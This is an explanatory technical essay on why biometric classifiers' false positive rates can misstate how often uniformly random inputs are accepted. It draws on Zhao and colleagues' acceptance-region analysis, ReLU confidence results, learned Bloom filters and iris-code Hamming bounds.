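# Classifier error rates and the success of random-input attacks

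## Error rates and the attacker who submits random inputs

Biometric verification checks a claim of identity against a bodily or behavioural trait, such as a face, a voice, a gait or a way of swiping a touchscreen. The program that does the checking, a verifier, has to distinguish the target user, whom it should accept, from an impostor, meaning anyone else. Many verifiers are machine-learning classifiers, and developers usually report their security as a false positive rate, which is the share of impostor samples that the classifier accepts. They measure that rate on samples from real people. An attacker who can bypass the camera or microphone and send data straight to the classifier can submit random numbers instead, and the probability that the classifier accepts them can be far higher or far lower than the false positive rate. Zhao, Asghar and Kaafar (2020) measured both probabilities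 on the same classifiers in *On the Resilience of Biometric Authentication Systems against Random Inputs*.

### How a verifier reaches its decision

The target user first enrols by giving several samples, such as photographs or recordings. Software turns each sample into a feature vector, a list of numbers of fixed length. Engineers choose some features by hand, such as the direction of a swipe, while others come from a neural network. For example, the face system that Zhao and colleagues rebuilt turns a photograph of 160 by 160 pixels into 512 numbers, none of which has an obvious meaning by itself. The software often then rescales each feature so that its lowest value in the data becomes 0 and its highest becomes 1. A sample with n features is then a point in the n-dimensional unit cube, [0,1]^n.

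A learning algorithm then trains a classifier to separate the target user's vectors, labeled "positive", from a selection of other users' vectors, labeled "negative". The classifier gives any point of the cube a score. The verifier accepts an input as the target user's if its score reaches a threshold and rejects it otherwise.

Two kinds of error follow. The false rejection rate (FRR) is the share of the target user's own samples that the verifier rejects, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of impostor samples that it accepts. Developers estimate both on samples that they kept out of training. Suppose they have ten of each, with these scores:

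- target user: 0.95, 0.91, 0.88, 0.84, 0.80, 0.77, 0.71, 0.66, 0.58, 0.42
- impostors: 0.62, 0.47, 0.39, 0.33, 0.28, 0.22, 0.17, 0.12, 0.08, 0.03

With the threshold at 0.50, the verifier turns away one of the user's samples (0.42) and lets in one impostor sample (0.62). Moving the threshold trades one error for the other:

| Threshold | FPR | FRR |
|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.00 |
| 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
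| 0.65 | 0.00 | 0.20 |

The equal error rate (EER) is the value of FPR and FRR at the threshold where they are equal, here 0.10. Papers often report it because it summarizes a whole system in one number. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows the full trade-off by plotting FPR against FRR at every threshold.

The names of these rates vary between papers, and the differences occasionally matter. Biometric papers often call the FPR the "false acceptance rate" (FAR) or "false match rate" (FMR). *Untargeted Near-collision Attacks on Biometrics* (Durbet, Grollemund and Thiry-Atighehchi, 2023) uses FMR for the matching component alone and FAR for the whole system, with FAR = FMR × (1 − FTA), where FTA is the failure-to-acquire rate, the chance that the system gets no sample of usable quality. An attacker who bypasses the sensor never has a failed capture, so the FMR is the rate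 to compare with. *Evaluation Scheme to Analyze Keystroke Dynamics Methods* (Dimaratos and Pöhn, 2024) lists "false positive rate" as another name for the false *rejection* rate, the reverse of the usage in Zhao and colleagues.

All these names for false acceptance rest on the assumption that the person trying to get in does nothing to fool the system. The FIDO Alliance, an industry body for login standards, certifies biometric components under its *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2021), which base the false accept rate on the zero-effort impostor. This is a person who presents their own face or finger as if logging in to their own account, without imitating anyone or manipulating anything, while the system compares it with somebody else's template, the reference data stored at enrolment. The international testing standard, ISO/IEC 19795-1 (ISO, 2021), similarly excludes from its scope the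 error rates of people who deliberately try to subvert a system. A low FPR is therefore evidence about how often the verifier confuses one person with another. Whether it is also evidence about other inputs depends on how those inputs relate to samples from people.

### One classifier, two sources of input

Fix one target user and one threshold. The classifier then divides the unit cube in two. The part that it accepts is the acceptance region, which Zhao and colleagues write as A = {x in [0,1]^n : f(x) = +1}, where f is the classifier and +1 stands for "accept". The FPR and the random-input attacker's chance of success are both probabilities of landing in this region:

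- FPR = Pr[f(x) = +1] when x is the feature vector of a sample from another person;
- AR = Pr[f(x) = +1] when x is uniformly random on [0,1]^n.

Both lines use the same classifier, user and threshold, and differ only in the distribution of x. AR is short for "acceptance region", but it denotes the region's volume. Because the whole cube has volume 1, this volume equals the probability that a uniformly random point falls in the region. If the region fills a fifth of the cube, the classifier accepts one random vector in five on average. Researchers can estimate AR without knowing the region's shape by submitting many random vectors and measuring the fraction that the classifier accepts.

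Even with a single feature, a classifier's error rates can differ from the success rate of random inputs. In an example from Zhao and colleagues, all of the target user's samples lie between 0 and 0.5, everyone else's lie between 0.5 and 1, and the classifier's boundary is at 0.5. The classifier makes no mistakes on anyone's samples, so the usual measures, FPR and FRR, are both zero. But it accepts half of the interval, so a uniformly random number succeeds half the time and an attacker needs two attempts on average.

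The FPR can also be much higher than AR. Suppose the target user's samples and half of all impostor samples fall between 0.40 and 0.45, and the classifier accepts only that interval. The FPR is then 0.50, which would make the verifier useless against ordinary people, while AR is only 0.05. So no general inequality connects the two quantities. These examples are deliberately crude, as Zhao and colleagues say of theirs, and they show what is possible rather than what is typical. Real samples from different people overlap, and real systems use dozens or hundreds of features, which changes how much of the cube the samples occupy.

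### What the attacker knows and can do

The attacker in Zhao and colleagues' model wants to pass as one particular user and has never seen a sample from that user. What the attacker has is an interface to the verifier that takes an input and returns accept or reject. The model adds three pieces of knowledge:

- the length of the input, that is, how many numbers the verifier expects;
- the range of values that each number can take;
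- the target's username or some other identifier.

The attacker does not know what kind of classifier is behind the interface, or even whether the trait is a face or a gait, and has no population data on which to base a guess. The interface answers only yes or no, nearly always no at first, and does not reveal the score. The attacker therefore cannot use hill-climbing, which involves altering an input little by little and keeping each change that raises the score.

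Zhao and colleagues argue against relying on a secret input length, because designers rarely treat it as sensitive and because a system's security should not depend on the secrecy of its design, a rule cryptographers call Kerckhoffs's principle. A stronger assumption is that the attacker can submit inputs by program, without going through the camera or touchscreen. Zhao and colleagues assume this ability for their experiments, but how often deployed products allow it is a separate question.

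Their model has two versions of the interface, which differ in where feature extraction happens. A *feature-vector interface* takes the list of numbers that extraction produces. Designers may choose it to reduce the amount of data sent, since an uncompressed colour image of 60 by 60 pixels takes about 10.8 kilobytes, while 512 features can fit into 512 bytes. A phone that extracts the features itself also doesn't have to send raw sensor data that could be used to track its owner. A *raw-input interface* takes the image, recording or swipe itself and extracts the features where the attacker can't reach the process.

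The interface determines which points of the cube an attacker can hit. An attacker who submits feature vectors directly can reach every point, and AR is exactly the chance that one uniformly random submission succeeds. Through a raw-input interface, the attacker chooses pixel colours, for example, and the extractor determines where in the cube the result lands. Zhao and colleagues therefore use a separate quantity, the raw acceptance rate (RAR), which is the chance that the classifier accepts a randomly generated raw input after feature extraction. In the notation above, RAR = Pr[f(g(z)) = +1], where z is the random raw input and g is the extractor.

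RAR has no fixed relation to AR. An extractor built for faces may send every noise image to the same small corner of the cube. The classifier then accepts nearly all noise if that corner lies inside the acceptance region, however small the region is, and nearly none otherwise. Unlike AR, RAR also depends on how one chooses to define a random raw input. For an image, an obvious choice is to give each pixel an independent random colour. A swipe is a series of positions over time, each dependent on the one before, so whoever generates random swipes has to decide how strong that dependence should be.

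### From one attempt to many

FPR, AR and RAR are all probabilities per attempt, and an attacker can usually try more than once. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the attacker needs 1/p attempts on average. The chance of at least one success within k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k, because the attacker fails only if all k attempts fail. For two attempts, this equals p + (1 − p)p. Dimaratos and Pöhn use this form to calculate that a false acceptance rate of 0.01 becomes 0.0199 when the verifier allows a second try.

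Setting p to the EER and then to the average AR shows how much the choice of rate matters. Zhao and colleagues measured both rates for one rebuilt face verifier.

| | p = 0.03 | p = 0.78 |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of attempts needed | 33.3 | 1.3 |
| Chance of success within 1 attempt | 3% | 78% |
| Within 2 attempts | 5.9% | 95.2% |
| Within 5 attempts | 14.1% | 99.9% |
| Within 10 attempts | 26.3% | over 99.9% |

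The row for five attempts is the relevant one for lockouts. The FIDO Alliance gives the example of a device that allows five biometric transactions and then falls back on another method, such as a PIN. That limit leaves an attacker with p = 0.03 roughly a one-in-seven chance of entry, but an attacker with p = 0.78 will almost certainly get in. The average number of attempts can mislead a little at low p, because a few very long runs of failure pull it up. Durbet and colleagues instead use the median, which is about ln 2 / p when p is small. At p = 0.03, the attacker's cumulative chance of success passes 50% on the 23rd attempt.

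Independence is a fair assumption for the random-input attacker, who draws a new vector for each attempt against an unchanged classifier. It is a poorer assumption for a human impostor, who will probably present much the same face after a rejection, so the formula tends to overstate how much repeated attempts help a single person.

The formula also applies to one user's classifier at a time. Suppose the average AR is 0.78 because 78% of users have an AR of 1 and the rest have an AR of 0. The attacker then gets into most accounts on the first attempt and never gets into the rest, so "1.3 attempts on average" is not true of any user. The distribution of AR across users therefore matters as much as its mean.

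### What earlier work would lead one to expect

Published work supports three different forecasts for the random-input attacker.

One forecast is that random inputs succeed at the FPR, so an attacker needs about 1/FPR attempts. Zhao and colleagues attribute this forecast to earlier research on fingerprint and face verification, but that research only partly supports it. In *Hill-Climbing and Brute-Force Attacks on Biometric Systems*, Martinez-Diaz, Fierrez-Aguilar and colleagues (2006) calculate that a fingerprint matcher with a false acceptance rate of 0.10% would withstand a brute-force attack for 1,000 attempts on average. However, their attacker submits templates from real fingers, and they add that random synthetic templates would take more attempts because the false acceptance rate is calculated from real ones. In *Hill-Climbing Attack to an Eigenface-Based Face Verification System*,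 Galbally, Fierrez and colleagues (2009) do the same calculation for faces and get 10,000 comparisons at a rate of 0.01%. They also note that an efficient attack of this kind requires a database of thousands of samples.

A later version, in Durbet and colleagues, is closer to the one that Zhao and colleagues criticise. It lets the attacker submit any template and still sets the chance of matching a given user equal to that user's FMR. That step needs a further premise, which Zhao and colleagues state in slides for their conference talk: the FPR indicates the attacker's success if the attacker's inputs have the same distribution as biometric data. There is no obvious reason to expect uniform noise to meet that condition.

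The opposite prediction is that random inputs almost never succeed. Zhao and colleagues cite *On the Leakage of Information in Biometric Authentication*, by Pagnin, Dimitrakakis and colleagues, for the conclusion that the chance of success shrinks exponentially as the number of features grows. That paper analyzes distance-based matchers, which accept an input only if it lies within a set distance of the user's stored template. Applying this conclusion to learned classifiers assumes that their acceptance regions are similarly compact, which the training procedure does not guarantee.

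The remaining forecast comes from Zhao and colleagues, who propose that classifiers accept random inputs at a rate that is often higher than the FPR and independent of it. Evidence for one of these two claims need not support the other. AR could exceed the FPR for most users and still rise and fall with it, in which case a developer could still use the FPR as a rough guide after correcting it. If AR is unrelated to the FPR, no correction will help, and the developer has to measure AR directly. Telling these cases apart requires comparing each user's AR with the same user's FPR, since averages over users can agree while individual users differ widely.

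## Why a low false positive rate does not limit random acceptance in a learned classifier

Zhao and colleagues give two short existence proofs that a large AR is not limited to classifiers that have only one or two features or are badly trained. If it were, an attacker's chance with random inputs could still be negligible in practice. Both proofs use the perceptron, a learning algorithm that searches for a flat boundary between two classes. A perceptron accepts an input x when w·x + b > 0, where w contains a weight for each feature, b is a constant, and w·x is the sum of each weight times its feature. During training, the algorithm goes through the examples and changes w and b only when it misclassifies one. If some flat boundary separates the two classes, the algorithm finds one after finitely many changes.

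### Zero errors and a large acceptance region

The weaker result is that AR can be positive even when FPR and FRR are both zero. This needs a proof because the data contain only finitely many samples from the target user, and a finite set of points has no volume. Suppose a flat boundary can separate the data, which include at least one sample x⁺ from the user, and the perceptron is trained until it makes no errors. Then w·x⁺ + b is greater than zero, and it stays greater than zero under any small enough change to x⁺. The classifier therefore accepts every point of the cube that is close enough to x⁺, and these points have positive volume even if x⁺ is in a corner.

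That volume may be far too small to help an attacker. If x⁺ lies a distance r from the boundary, the argument guarantees only a cube of side r/√n, with volume (r/√n)^n. For r = 0.5 and 512 features, this is about 10^−848.

The stronger result is that AR can be at least 1/2 with the same perfect error rates. The proof extends the earlier single-feature example to n features. The first feature is above 0.5 for the target user and below 0.5 for everyone else, and the others can take any values. The perceptron starts with a weight of 1 on the first feature, 0 on all the others, and b = −0.5, so it accepts exactly those inputs whose first feature exceeds 0.5. This classifies every sample correctly, so the algorithm stops at once, and AR is 1/2. The data are unusually easy to separate and the starting weights already solve the problem, but AR stays at 1/2 however large n is. Therefore, not every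 learned classifier makes the attacker's chances fall exponentially as n grows.

In the same construction, classifiers with identical error rates can have very different AR. If the first feature is above 0.9 for the target user and below 0.1 for everyone else, a boundary anywhere between 0.1 and 0.9 makes no errors. AR can then be anything from 0.1 to 0.9, and no test on samples from people would distinguish between these classifiers.

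More generally, let the target user's samples fill a region of volume v₊, and let everyone else's fill a separate region of volume v₋. An error-free classifier has to accept all of the user's region and reject all of the others', but it can label the rest of the cube either way. Hence

v₊ ≤ AR ≤ 1 − v₋,

and every value in this range is possible, because a classifier could accept the user's region plus any part of the remainder. With v₊ = 0.05 and v₋ = 0.20, for example, AR can lie anywhere from 0.05 to 0.80. When the two classes fill half of the cube each, there is no remainder and AR has to be 0.5. The freedom comes entirely from the empty space, so it matters how much of the cube is empty.

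### How little of the cube real samples occupy

With many features, nearly all of the feature space is empty. If the target user's samples span at most a fraction c of each feature's range, they lie inside a box that fills at most c^n of the space, where n is the number of features. For c = 1/2, this bound is 0.25 with two features, about 0.001 with ten and about 7 × 10^−155 with 512. (Zhao and colleagues mistakenly print c^−n, which would exceed 1, but their figure for c = 1/2, 2^−n, is correct.) Even for c = 0.9, the bound with 512 features is only about 4 × 10^−24.

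To apply this to data, Zhao and colleagues divide each feature's range into equal bins and count the filled ones, meaning those that contain more than a few samples. They illustrate the method with one feature from their face data, using 100 bins. The target user's 400 samples fill 35 bins, and an equal number of samples from ten other people fill 50. The two classes share nine of these bins, so 24 remain unfilled. If all 512 features looked like this one, the points with every feature in a filled bin would make up 0.76^512 of the cube, or about 10^−61.

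Their estimates for the whole face data set are more generous, because they count everything between a feature's lowest and highest observed value as filled. Over 10,000 random draws of the data, the target user's box had an average volume of about 6 × 10^−98 and the other users' box about 1 × 10^−55. These volumes correspond to spans of roughly 65% and 78% per feature, so neither class is tightly bunched in any single feature. The standard deviations are about 36 and 17 times the averages, so a few draws with unusually wide spans dominate the averages, and the typical volume is smaller still.

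The inequality for AR assumed separate regions, but boxes this wide can overlap. Even so, the FPR does not limit AR, because the samples of both classes lie inside the boxes, which together fill only about 10^−55 of the cube. A classifier can therefore separate the two classes without error and have practically any AR between 0 and 1.

Touchscreen data, with only 27 features, are less extreme. The target user's box has an average volume of just under 1.3 × 10^−4, so a classifier that accepted only that box would still reject all but about one in 7,800 random vectors. The prediction that random inputs almost never succeed would therefore hold for a classifier that accepted only inputs close to the user's samples, like a matcher that accepts only inputs near a stored template.

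### What training does with the empty space

Training gives a learned classifier little reason to stay close. The usual procedure minimizes an average loss over the m training examples,

(1/m) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ),

where yᵢ is the correct label of example xᵢ and ℓ measures how wrong the classifier's output is. A point in the empty space appears in no term of this sum. Two classifiers that give the same outputs on the examples have the same loss, even if one accepts all of the empty space and the other rejects all of it. Zhao and colleagues list this missing penalty among the reasons for a large AR. They add that a boundary drawn tightly around the enrolment samples is undesirable in any case, since the classifier would then overfit and might reject the user's next photograph.

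Many algorithms also add a regularization term, which penalizes complicated functions. In the empty space, this only favours simpler shapes, regardless of which label would be safer there. Testing on held-out samples doesn't expose the problem either, because those samples come from people too. Random-input attacks deliberately violate the premise that test data follow the same distribution as training data, which *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues, 2021) calls the "closed-set assumption".

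The labels in the empty space therefore depend mostly on the form of the classifier. A flat boundary divides the entire cube, however small the clusters on either side. A decision tree tests one feature at a time, such as whether feature 12 is above 0.4, so each leaf covers a box that often extends to the edge of the cube. A support vector machine with a radial kernel adds up bumps centred on training examples, plus a constant. Far from every example, the bumps fade away and the constant determines the label, so the classifier may accept or reject an entire vast region.

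AR need not be large, but a low FPR does not guarantee that it is small. One could reasonably expect a classifier to reject more random points than it accepts, because impostor samples come from many people and spread more widely than one user's, so a random point is more likely to resemble them. Whether this happens depends on the data and the algorithm.

### Confident predictions far from the training data

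Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that a large class of neural networks is highly confident about inputs far enough from the training data. A developer therefore cannot rely on a strict confidence threshold to keep such inputs out.

A ReLU network alternates weighted sums with the function max(0, t), which replaces negative numbers by zero. The effect is to divide the input space into finitely many flat-sided regions. Within each region, the outputs are given by f(x) = Vx + a, for a matrix V and a vector a that belong to that region. There is one output for each class, and a formula known as softmax turns the outputs into confidences that add up to 1:

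confidence in class k = e^{f_k(x)} / Σ_r e^{f_r(x)}.

The theorem assumes that no two rows of V are identical in any region, so no two classes' outputs change in exactly the same way. Then, for almost every input x, the network's confidence in some class at the scaled input αx tends to 1 as α grows. Hein and colleagues consider the assumption about V very weak, and find it hard to imagine it failing for a normally trained network unless the output is constant. If it fails in one region, only the points in that region lose the guarantee.

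The proof moves an input outward along a straight line from the origin. Because the regions are convex, the line cannot return to one it has left, and because there are finitely many, it eventually stays in one region. From then on, each output changes at a constant rate as α grows, and the output with the highest rate exceeds the others by a margin that grows without limit. For example, if a verifier's "accept" output is 2α + 1 along such a line and its "reject" output is α + 3, the difference is α − 2, so the confidence in "accept" is 0.50 at α = 2, about 0.95 at α = 5 and about 0.9997 at α = 10.

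This behaviour comes from the architecture. Hein and colleagues also prove that radial basis function networks, whose outputs are sums of bumps centred on training examples with no added constant, approach equal confidence in every class far from the data. With two classes that means 1/2, so any threshold clearly above 1/2 would reject such inputs. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, treat the ReLU result as established but warn that it does not automatically carry over to smooth activation functions. The network they measured, which used the smooth GELU function, diverged on both sides, even though a single GELU unit flattens to zero on one side.

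The theorem does not establish whether a verifier that takes features between 0 and 1 will accept many random inputs, for two reasons. First, the attacker can scale an input only until its largest feature reaches 1. A ReLU network's outputs are continuous and therefore bounded on the cube, so confidence cannot come arbitrarily close to 1 there, and the line may leave the cube before it reaches the last region. Hein and colleagues note that the theorem does not directly apply to images, whose pixel values have the same limits. Second, the theorem does not determine which class gets the high confidence. A verifier that rejected every distant input with a confidence of 0.999 would satisfy the theorem and have an AR close to zero.

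Hein and colleagues' experiments with noise images are more informative about bounded inputs. They trained one network on each of four standard image collections and then gave each network noise images. Half had uniformly random pixels, and half were training images with the pixels shuffled. They blurred all the noise images and stretched the contrast back to the full range. The last column below gives the share of noise images that pass when the confidence threshold is set to let through 95% of real test images.

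| Training images | Test error | Mean confidence, test images | Mean confidence, noise | Noise passing the 95% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.51% | 0.991 | 0.463 | 0% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 3.53% | 0.980 | 0.720 | 32.5% |
| CIFAR-10 (objects, 10 classes) | 8.87% | 0.949 | 0.825 | 81.8% |
| CIFAR-100 (objects, 100 classes) | 31.97% | 0.751 | 0.614 | 92.8% |

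In biometric terms, the threshold fixes the false rejection rate at 5%, and the last column resembles a raw acceptance rate. That column probably overstates an attacker's success rate against one account, because it counts confident classifications into any class, whereas a verifier would count only those into the target user's class. Noise passed the threshold more often on the collections with higher test error, but there are only four collections and they differ in many other ways, so this is weak evidence for a general relation.

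No noise image passed the digit network's threshold, but scaling up the noise produced confident mistakes. Hein and colleagues took uniform noise images and multiplied every pixel by the smallest factor that produced 99.9% confidence. The median factor for this network was 1.5. They then set every value above 1 to 1, the top of the permitted range, and 98.7% of the images still received more than 95% confidence. For the other three networks the share was at least 99.8%, even though the median factors were between 8 and 28, and a factor of 8 leaves almost nine in ten pixels at full brightness. The permitted range therefore contains inputs that are confidently misclassified, but an attacker who draws uniformly at random may seldom hit them, so searching for such inputs cannot replace measuring AR.

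### When the false positive rate does limit AR

The FPR does limit AR if impostor samples reach every part of the cube. Let p(x) be the probability density of impostor feature vectors, scaled so that uniform noise has density 1 everywhere, and suppose that p(x) is at least d at every point, for some d > 0. The FPR is the integral of p over the acceptance region, which is at least d times the region's volume. Therefore

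AR ≤ FPR / d.

For a single feature with impostor density p(x) = 0.2 + 1.6x, the lowest density is 0.2, at x = 0. If the FPR is 0.03, the AR is at most 0.03/0.2 = 0.15. A classifier that accepts the interval from 0 to about 0.105 has this FPR, and its AR of about 0.105 is within the limit.

The condition becomes much harder to meet as the number of features grows, because the lowest densities of independent features multiply. Even if impostor density never fell below 0.9 in any single feature, d would be 0.9^n. For an FPR of 0.03, the limit on random acceptance would then exceed 1 from 34 features onward and exclude nothing. Real face features are much less evenly distributed than this, as about a quarter of the range in the illustrated feature was empty.

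If we relax the condition and let the density fall below d on a part of the cube with volume u, the classifier might accept all of that part with almost no increase in FPR. The limit then becomes AR ≤ FPR/d + u. For the face data, u is so close to 1 that this inequality barely restricts AR, which restates the empty-space argument.

A tester can fill the gap artificially. Suppose that a share L of the negative test samples is uniform noise and the rest come from people. The FPR on this mixed test set is

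mixed FPR = L × AR + (1 − L) × FPR on people,

and since the last term cannot be negative, AR is at most the mixed FPR divided by L. With 20% noise and a mixed FPR of 0.03, AR is at most 0.15. If the tester also knows that the FPR on people alone is 0.02, the equation gives AR exactly: (0.03 − 0.016)/0.2 = 0.07. The share of noise has to be larger than the mixed FPR for the limit to mean anything. With 1% noise and the same 0.03, the limit would be 3.

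This second inequality holds for any distribution of people's samples and any number of features. It is a special case of the density inequality, because mixing in a share L of uniform noise raises the density of the test samples to at least L everywhere. It applies to noise in the test set, whether or not the developer also trained on noise. A finite test adds the usual sampling error. In practice, reporting the two rates separately is simpler, since random vectors take almost no effort to generate.

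### Learned Bloom filters

Computer scientists encountered the same problem outside biometrics with the Bloom filter, a data structure that records a set of keys, such as known malicious web addresses, in much less memory than a full list would take. It always returns yes for a key in the set, but sometimes also for something outside it, which is a false positive. The filter consists of an array of bits, initially all 0, and k hash functions, each of which converts any query into an effectively random position in the array. Storing a key sets its k positions to 1, and the filter returns yes to a query if all k of its positions hold a 1. If a fraction ρ of the bits are 1, the false positive probability is ρ^k. With ten bits per key and seven hash functions, this is about 0.8%.

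The randomness here comes from the hash functions, so the probability does not depend on where the query comes from. Mitzenmacher (2018), in *A Model for Learned Bloom Filters and Related Structures*, describes an adversary who knows the whole set and picks any non-key before the filter exists. The false positive probability is still ρ^k. A false positive rate measured on one set of distinct queries is therefore a good estimate of the rate on any other such set, provided that nobody chose the queries with knowledge of the hash functions. The guarantee does not cover an attacker who adapts, such as the spammer in Naor and Yogev's (2014) *Bloom Filters in Adversarial Environments*, who tries email addresses against a white list and chooses the next ones according to which messages got through.

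A *learned* Bloom filter puts a trained model in front. The model gives each query y a score f(y), and the filter answers yes if the score reaches a threshold τ. Otherwise it passes the query to a smaller standard filter, the backup, which holds the keys that the model missed. This can save memory, but it changes what the false positive rate means. Mitzenmacher (2019), in *A Model for Learned Bloom Filters, and Optimizing by Sandwiching*, defines that rate only relative to a distribution D of queries outside the set:

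Pr_D[f(y) ≥ τ] + (1 − Pr_D[f(y) ≥ τ]) × F(B),

where F(B) is the backup's own false positive rate. The probability Pr_D[f(y) ≥ τ] is the same kind of quantity as FPR and AR, the chance that an input from a stated source lands in a fixed region.

Mitzenmacher proves that the false positive rate on a test set is close to the rate on later queries if both come from D. The probability that the two rates differ by ε or more shrinks exponentially with ε² times the size of the smaller set. With 100,000 test samples and 100,000 later queries, the bound in the proof gives a probability of at most 2.7% that the rates differ by 0.01 or more. The theorem does not apply if the later queries come from a different distribution.

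In Mitzenmacher's example, the possible queries are the whole numbers from 0 to 999,999. The set has 1,000 keys, of which 500 are random numbers between 1,000 and 2,000 and 500 are scattered elsewhere. The model learns to accept every number between 1,000 and 2,000, including about 500 non-keys, and the backup stores the scattered keys. Suppose the backup has a false positive rate of 0.0005. The table compares the learned filter with a standard filter built for a false positive rate of 0.001 for non-key queries.

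| Queries drawn uniformly from | Rate of the model alone | Learned filter in total | Standard filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 999,999 | 0.0005 | 0.0010 | 0.0010 |
| 0 to 99,999 | 0.0050 | 0.0055 | 0.0010 |
| 1,000 to 2,000 | 1 | 1 | 0.0010 |

Mitzenmacher reports a false positive rate of 0.0002 for the model alone on the full range and a total rate of 0.0022 on the smaller one. These figures do not follow from the set-up, but it does imply that the model's rate is roughly ten times higher on the smaller range.

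Uniform queries are harmless in this example because the model accepts only a thousandth of the full range. Mitzenmacher points out that the dependence on queries can therefore be an advantage. A biometric verifier may do the opposite, accepting few people's samples but a large part of the input space where no real samples fall. It also cannot simply adopt hashing as protection, because two photographs of the same person are never identical and an ordinary hash function would send them to unrelated positions.

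Later work has kept this analysis and tried to repair the weakness. In *Adversary Resilient Learned Bloom Filters*, Almashaqbeh, Bishop and Tirmazi (2024) define several kinds of attacker who adapt their queries. They prove two learned designs secure against these attackers, assuming that one-way functions (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse) exist. According to *Adversarially Robust Bloom Filters* (2025), both designs combine earlier secure versions of the standard filter with a partitioned learned filter, which uses the model's score to choose which of several backups handles a key.

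In *How to Train Your Filter*, Sabale, Gatterbauer and Pandey (2026) tested how much the query distribution matters, using four data sets of web addresses, malware and network traffic. When queries matched the training data, learned filters had up to 100 times fewer false positives than the alternatives. They then drew queries from the same data sets but with very unequal frequencies, proportional to 1/i^1.5 for the i-th element. The learned filters' false positive rates varied widely between rebuilt versions of the same filter, from near zero on some data sets to almost 50% on one list of blocked web addresses. At those frequencies, the most common element makes up about 38% of all queries, so a false positive on that element alone can account for most of the rate.

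In another test, Sabale and colleagues repeated queries that had already produced false positives, and the learned filters' false positive rates rose with the share of repeats. An adaptive filter's rate stayed low throughout because it corrects each false positive after receiving feedback, for instance from a database lookup that finds nothing. A verifier that has just accepted a random vector as its user normally receives no such feedback.

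## Why random inputs rarely succeed against distance-based matchers

A distance-based matcher accepts inputs that fall within a ball around the user's stored template, and the threshold sets the ball's size. A ball of useful size leaves out nearly all of a high-dimensional feature space, whereas a learned boundary can enclose any amount of empty space. Pagnin and colleagues based their 2014 forecast that random inputs almost never succeed on this kind of matcher.

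### The volume of a ball

Suppose that templates are strings of n bits. The Hamming distance between two strings is the number of positions in which they differ. Let the matcher accept any input that differs from the template in at most a share t of the positions, with t below 1/2. The chance that it accepts a uniformly random string is then

AR ≤ 2^(−n(1 − h(t))),

where h(t) = −t log₂ t − (1 − t) log₂(1 − t) is the binary entropy, which rises from 0 at t = 0 to 1 at t = 1/2.

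A short argument limits how many strings can lie in the ball of radius tn around the template. Suppose each bit of the template is flipped independently with probability t. A given string that differs from the template in i positions then appears with probability t^i (1 − t)^(n−i), which shrinks as i grows. At the edge of the ball, where i = tn, this probability is 2^(−n h(t)), so every string in the ball has at least that probability. Because the probabilities sum to at most 1, the ball contains at most 2^(n h(t)) of the 2^n possible strings, and a uniformly random string falls inside it with probability at most 2^(−n(1 − h(t))). For t = 0.32, 1 − h(t) is about 0.096, and every extra 100 bits divides this last bound by about 750.

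Choosing the guesses cleverly doesn't help much. A guess succeeds only if the template lies in the ball around it, so k guesses, in any order, succeed against at most a fraction k × AR of all possible templates. Pagnin and colleagues relate the attacker's problem to set covering (covering the whole space with as few balls as possible) and to sampling without replacement (never repeating a guess). The exact chance of success also depends on how much the balls overlap, and Durbet and colleagues consider it intractable because there is no practical way to compute the overlap of three or more Hamming balls. The upper limit can be calculated without knowing the overlap.

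For this kind of matcher, AR therefore depends only on n and t. It is the same for every user, and a developer can calculate it without submitting any random vectors.

The same thing happens with real-valued features in the unit cube. In 512 dimensions, a ball of radius 3 has a volume below 10^−135. That radius is three times the cube's side length, but a random point is typically about 6.5 from the centre of the cube and further from a template anywhere else. The matcher would start to accept random inputs if its threshold approached that distance, so the exponential result depends on a threshold well below it.

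### Iris codes

Iris recognition shows how far apart the two rates can be, because its false matches follow a simple formula. *How Iris Recognition Works* (Daugman, 2004) describes a method that turns the texture of an iris into 2,048 bits and compares two irises by the share of bits that differ. Each bit is about equally likely to be 0 or 1, so codes from different eyes differ in about half their bits.

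If all 2,048 bits were independent, the share of bits that differ between two irises' codes would almost always be close to 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.011. In 9.1 million comparisons between different irises, Daugman found a wider spread, which matched that of the share of heads in 249 tosses of a fair coin. The spread is wider because neighbouring bits are correlated, since features of the iris tend to extend outward from the pupil and affect several bits at once.

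The bound therefore gives very different results for the two kinds of input. At a threshold of t = 0.32:

| Input | Effective number of coin tosses | Bound on the chance of acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| Uniformly random bits | 2,048 | 1 × 10^−59 |
| Another person's iris | 249 | 7 × 10^−8 |

The second row treats iris comparisons as exactly binomial, which is a well-tested approximation. Both figures are also upper bounds. At a threshold of 0.333, for example, the bound for other people's irises is 7 × 10^−7, about eleven times the 1 in 16 million that Daugman calculates from the fitted curve. Corrections of this size are negligible compared with a gap of more than 50 orders of magnitude, so the FPR of such a matcher still greatly overstates a random attacker's chances.

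Later tests on far more irises support the formula for people. In *Probing the Uniqueness and Randomness of IrisCodes* (Daugman, 2006), 200 billion comparisons between different irises again closely followed a binomial curve. The closest pair disagreed in about 26% of the bits compared, so a threshold of 0.32 would have wrongly matched that pair. *Quick Primer*, a guide to the method on the website of Cambridge's computer science department, reports that the US standards agency NIST confirmed the predicted false match rates in a trillion comparisons.

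Real iris-recognition systems have to allow for head tilt. Daugman's method does this by comparing each pair of codes at several relative rotations and keeping the best match. Using seven rotations multiplies the chance of a false match by at most seven, whether the input is random or comes from another person's iris.

Eyelids and reflections matter much more, because the matcher ignores the bits that they hide. In the 2006 version, Daugman rescales each score according to the number m of bits actually compared:

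normalized distance = 0.5 − (0.5 − raw distance) × √(m/911).

With 911 bits compared, the formula leaves the raw distance unchanged, and the bound on the chance that random bits match at a threshold of 0.32 is 6 × 10^−27. With all 2,048 compared, the raw distance only has to be below 0.38, and the bound is about 10^−26. The 10^−59 bound therefore applies to a matcher that compares every bit and does not rescale. Rescaling also protects against an attacker who submits a code that marks nearly all of its own bits as hidden. Such a code could otherwise match through a few chance agreements, unless the matcher required a minimum number of bits. After rescaling, even perfect agreement on 118 bits falls just short of a match.

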